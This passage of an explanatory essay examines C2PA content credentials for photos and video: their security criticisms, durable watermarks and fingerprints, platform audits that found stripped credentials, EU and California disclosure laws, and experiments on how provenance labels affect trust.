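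The criticism of C2PA's approval process may be harder to answer. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the required evaluation relies largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. They want independent security audits, and advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. An insurer that uses one company's camera and checking software avoids different tools giving different results, but has to trust that company.

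C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The Microsoft report, which came out before their paper, shows that at least one founder of C2PA agrees with part of their criticism. It recommends regularly updating the lists of trusted signers and continuing to try to break the standard in order to improve it.

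### Whether durable credentials solve the problem of removal

All these attacks take some effort, but removing the record takes almost none. C2PA's answer to removal is what the NSA guidance calls Durable Content Credentials, which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. If the record is stripped, a checking service can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to find a stored copy. The fingerprint is a "soft" hash calculated from the picture's general appearance, so it stays the same after minor edits that would change an ordinary hash.

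Farid described the same combination to the senators as a stool with three legs. He said no single leg was enough, but together they removed "a nice chunk of the problem". He also said the combination was not bulletproof and people would attack it. In his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he called content credentials an important step but "not infallible".

In a Microsoft study, Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the record was still attached and passed every check, or it was missing but the watermark led to a stored copy whose ordinary hash matched the file.

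The second situation applies only if the platform hasn't also compressed or resized the picture, because either change stops the ordinary hash from matching. The watermark may still survive and lead to the right record, but it can't show that the picture is otherwise unchanged. Young and colleagues class this as a low-confidence result and recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence ones.

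Fingerprints are weaker still, because different pictures can produce the same soft hash. A person should therefore review each possible match, and storing enough material for that is expensive. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and warn that a public decoder could let attackers test their attempts.

Durable credentials are therefore more useful to an investigator than to someone looking at a feed. If a protester's video loses its record when it is shared on social media, a watermark could lead an investigator to the stored record, which includes the original time, place and hash. The investigator could then ask the protester for the original file and, if it still exists, check it against that hash.

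## Whether credentials reach viewers and whom they help

Signing is most useful to people who can require signed photos, such as insurers and lenders. Social media users can't, and tests in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms removed the signed records or often failed to label AI-generated content.

### Businesses that can require signed photos

In his 2025 essay, Ibrahim wrote that authenticated images had cut processing times for car-warranty claims by nearly 70%, and that similar technology had cut waits by nearly 80% in business credentialing, the process of checking that a company is what it claims to be. He attributed both figures to "recent studies" but did not name the studies or give the number of cases. Truepic sells its services for both purposes, so the figures need independent confirmation.

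The figures also measure speed rather than accuracy. Ibrahim compared the credentialing system with slow, manual inspections, and replacing a visit with a phone photo saves time whether or not the photo is signed. The signature may make a lender willing to accept the photo, but the 80% figure doesn't show how much of the saving depends on it.

Ibrahim's example of warranty fraud shows more clearly what signing adds. He described networks that reused existing images to file thousands of false claims, a scheme known as the "golden part". Point-of-capture signing makes an old file useless for such claims. A dishonest garage could still photograph the same broken part for two claims, so the warranty company would also need to check something like a serial number.

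Businesses do seem to find the technology worth paying for. Ibrahim told the House in 2023 that hundreds of them, including Equifax and Ford, used Truepic's secure camera every day, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. A group of experts convened by Tech Policy Press, which included Ibrahim, also concluded that provenance might be most useful, and easiest to adopt, in business.

### Project Providence in Ukraine

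The best example outside business is Project Providence, which Truepic and Microsoft set up to document war damage in Ukraine. Ibrahim told senators in November 2023 that the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian group working with the US Agency for International Development, had used the system to record the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites over the previous year. According to the group, prosecutors had since opened at least ten investigations using the images.

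Opening an investigation is an early step, and Ibrahim's statement does not show that a court accepted the pictures or that they affected a case. The group that counted the investigations and the company that reported them had both helped run the project. Golaszewski and colleagues have since advised against relying on C2PA for legal evidence until its designers fix its security faults.

Still, the project gave people outside a company a practical way to use signed photos. The teams had several advantages that the protesters Ibrahim saw in Damascus lacked. They had the right camera before they started work, and they could deliver their files without a social network. A prosecutor could ask the photographer to testify, and someone could go back to check the damaged buildings, which usually stay in place.

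### What social platforms do with credentials

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters tested whether a credential would survive being posted online. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), they made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. Every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", in a description that viewers had to click to see.

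The test used only one clip, but the result was the same on all eight platforms. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee. The clip was synthetic, but a platform that discards its whole record would presumably also discard the record of a protester's clip.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. Its reporters published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA's work, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally.

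Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In its report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%, YouTube about 50% and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Much of the remaining failure came from incompatible systems. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, explains the problem in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the ordinary metadata, so it recognised the Google and OpenAI files but missed Meta's. Pinterest read both kinds but could not interpret Google's more complex version of the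 C2PA record. Ibrahim argued for an open standard mainly because every program could read it, which these companies had not yet achieved.

Neither audit measured how often platforms preserve the records on genuine photos, which matters more to Ibrahim's original argument. The task they tested should have been easier, since the reporters used well-known tools and did not try to hide where the files came from.

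Truepic acknowledged the slow progress in *From 'Mirror of Reflection' to AI slop*, an undated post published after the release of Sora 2. The company said that AI tools had spread faster than Content Credentials, and that most AI platforms had not adopted responsible labelling "and may never do so". Its staff had recently made a deepfake in ten minutes, comparable to one that had taken the company and its partners several months in 2023. Truepic used the comparison to argue that businesses need authentication, so admitting the slow progress also helps its sales. But the admission is hard to reconcile with the hope that credentials will soon become as ordinary as secure web browsing.

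### Disclosure duties in December 2026

Laws now require some of what companies had promised to do voluntarily, but the duties in force in December 2026 mainly concern AI-generated content. In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

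Under Article 50, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

People and organisations covered by the law must disclose that their deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest are artificial. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from another law firm, COBALT, nobody has to mark files that were circulating before 2 August.

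California's rules for AI companies also took effect on 2 August. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that companies covered by the law must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one. They must also offer the public a free tool for detecting AI content. The state can seek civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue.

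The California duties closest to Ibrahim's demands have not started. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for large online platforms. According to the National Law Review, these include social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. The platforms will have to detect provenance data and make it easy to find information on whether AI generated or altered a file.

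For now, a protester in Europe or California can't use either law to make a social network display the record on a genuine video. Article 50 applies to those who provide or use AI systems, and California's platform rules don't take effect for another few weeks.

### What a missing credential tells a viewer

Most people who see an unsigned picture can learn very little from the missing signature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people upload 100 million files, of which 1 million are fakes and none of those is signed. The chance that an unsigned file is fake then depends on how many of the 99 million genuine files are signed:

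| Genuine files signed | Genuine files unsigned | Chance that an unsigned file is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 million | 1% |
| 50% | 49.5 million | 2% |
| 90% | 9.9 million | 9% |
| 99% | 1 million | 50% |

If no fakes are signed, the chance that an unsigned file is fake is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)), where *p* is the share of uploads that are fake and *s* is the share of genuine files that are signed. If 1% of uploads are fake and photographers sign 90% of genuine files, about ten out of eleven unsigned files are still genuine.

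For a viewer, *s* is the share of genuine files that arrive with the record intact. If photographers sign 90% of genuine files but platforms strip half of those records, only 45% arrive signed, and the chance that an unsigned file is fake drops from 9% to just under 2%. Stripping therefore removes information about every file, including those that never had a record.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". That is a good rule at today's low levels of signing. For example, a lack of credentials would be a very weak reason for a Security Council delegate to call a protester's video fake.

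The argument would get stronger if Ibrahim's campaign succeeded. In the last row of the table, an unsigned video is as likely to be fake as real, even though the protester who filmed it has done nothing differently. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, told The Washington Post about a similar danger, in which people must mistrust all photos and videos until someone authenticates them.

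### How credentials change what people believe

In 2023, Ibrahim recommended an early experiment on this question to senators as a good starting point. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated each post for trust and accuracy on five-point scales, then rated it again after the researchers added provenance information.

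The provenance information helped people recognise deceptive composites, which combine parts of different pictures, and lowered their accuracy ratings for these images by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But faulty records also lowered accuracy ratings for posts with truthful claims, by 0.45 points when the record was marked incomplete and by 1.24 when it was marked invalid. In feeds that included faulty records, an intact record raised the rating of a truthful post by only 0.20 points.

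Participants said they understood the display, rating its clarity 4.11 out of 5 on average. Yet some treated a problem with the record as a problem with the picture, and one suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". This confusion is a practical danger because a messaging app can invalidate a genuine photo's record just by shrinking the file. Only a few posts carried faulty records, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Three of the five researchers worked for founders of C2PA, two at Adobe and one at the BBC, yet they reported this unfavourable result.

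A much larger experiment had more favorable results for publishers. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Compared with no label, a Content Credentials logo raised trust in the news source by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A label with details such as the source, date and place raised it by 0.29 points, and one with a full account of verification and editing raised it by 0.50.

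But the researchers deliberately left out AI-generated images, so they did not test whether labels help people tell real pictures from fake ones. They also filled some gaps in the provenance details with invented or standard text, and trust still rose. The least trusted news sources gained slightly more than the most trusted ones. This helps honest publishers with poor reputations, but it might help dishonest publishers too.

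Other recent experiments tested labels on AI images rather than credentials on genuine photos. C2PA records now supply some of these labels. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims, each shown with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the claims shown with them, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images.

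Someone who takes a missing AI label as a sign of truth is easy to fool with a real photo and a false caption. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) measured a related effect among 877 German Instagram users. In the groups shown labels, only half of the AI images had them. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. The increase is small, but Indicator's audits suggest that real platforms also label only some AI images.

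Ibrahim's worry about doubt spreading to genuine pictures also has experimental support. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a wire-service photo or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photo thought it was synthetic. People who believed this were less interested in the outlet's newsletter and thought less of its quality, by about 10 percentage points in each case. Photo credits and AI labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the picture came from. A Content Credential offers more detail than a photo credit, but viewers must first notice and understand it.

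### Witnesses who cannot sign

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, which Ibrahim listed as a C2PA member in 2023, supports provenance but worries about what the records might reveal. At the House hearing that year, he described provenance as a "recipe" showing how people made, edited and distributed a file. He warned about surveillance and the stifling of free speech, and said that systems should not collect personally identifiable information by default for content not made with AI.

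Ibrahim's opt-in principle protects a protester from having to disclose a location, but it doesn't stop viewers from distrusting an unsigned video. The video may be unsigned because the protester has an old phone, has never heard of credentials, or has a good reason to leave no trace. A protester also usually gets only one chance to film, whereas an insurance customer whose phone can't run the secure camera can ask for an inspector instead.

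California may also move away from Ibrahim's preferred default. According to *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, device makers will have to embed hidden disclosures in what their cameras and microphones record unless the user opts out. This would make signed records much more common, but someone filming in secret would have to know about the setting and turn it off.

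In *Pyrite or Panic*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Wilde (2025) starts from the same problem as Ibrahim but argues for improving institutional safeguards rather than digital ones.

This approach can help someone whose video is unsigned. A court or newsroom can interview the person who filmed it, look for other recordings of the same event, and compare the buildings and weather with independent evidence. But this work takes time and persuades only people who trust the institution doing it. A government that dismisses a protester's video as fake can also accuse the investigators of bias.

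The two approaches can also work together. In Project Providence, the signed record gave prosecutors evidence of when and where someone took a photo, but they still had to establish who had destroyed the building.
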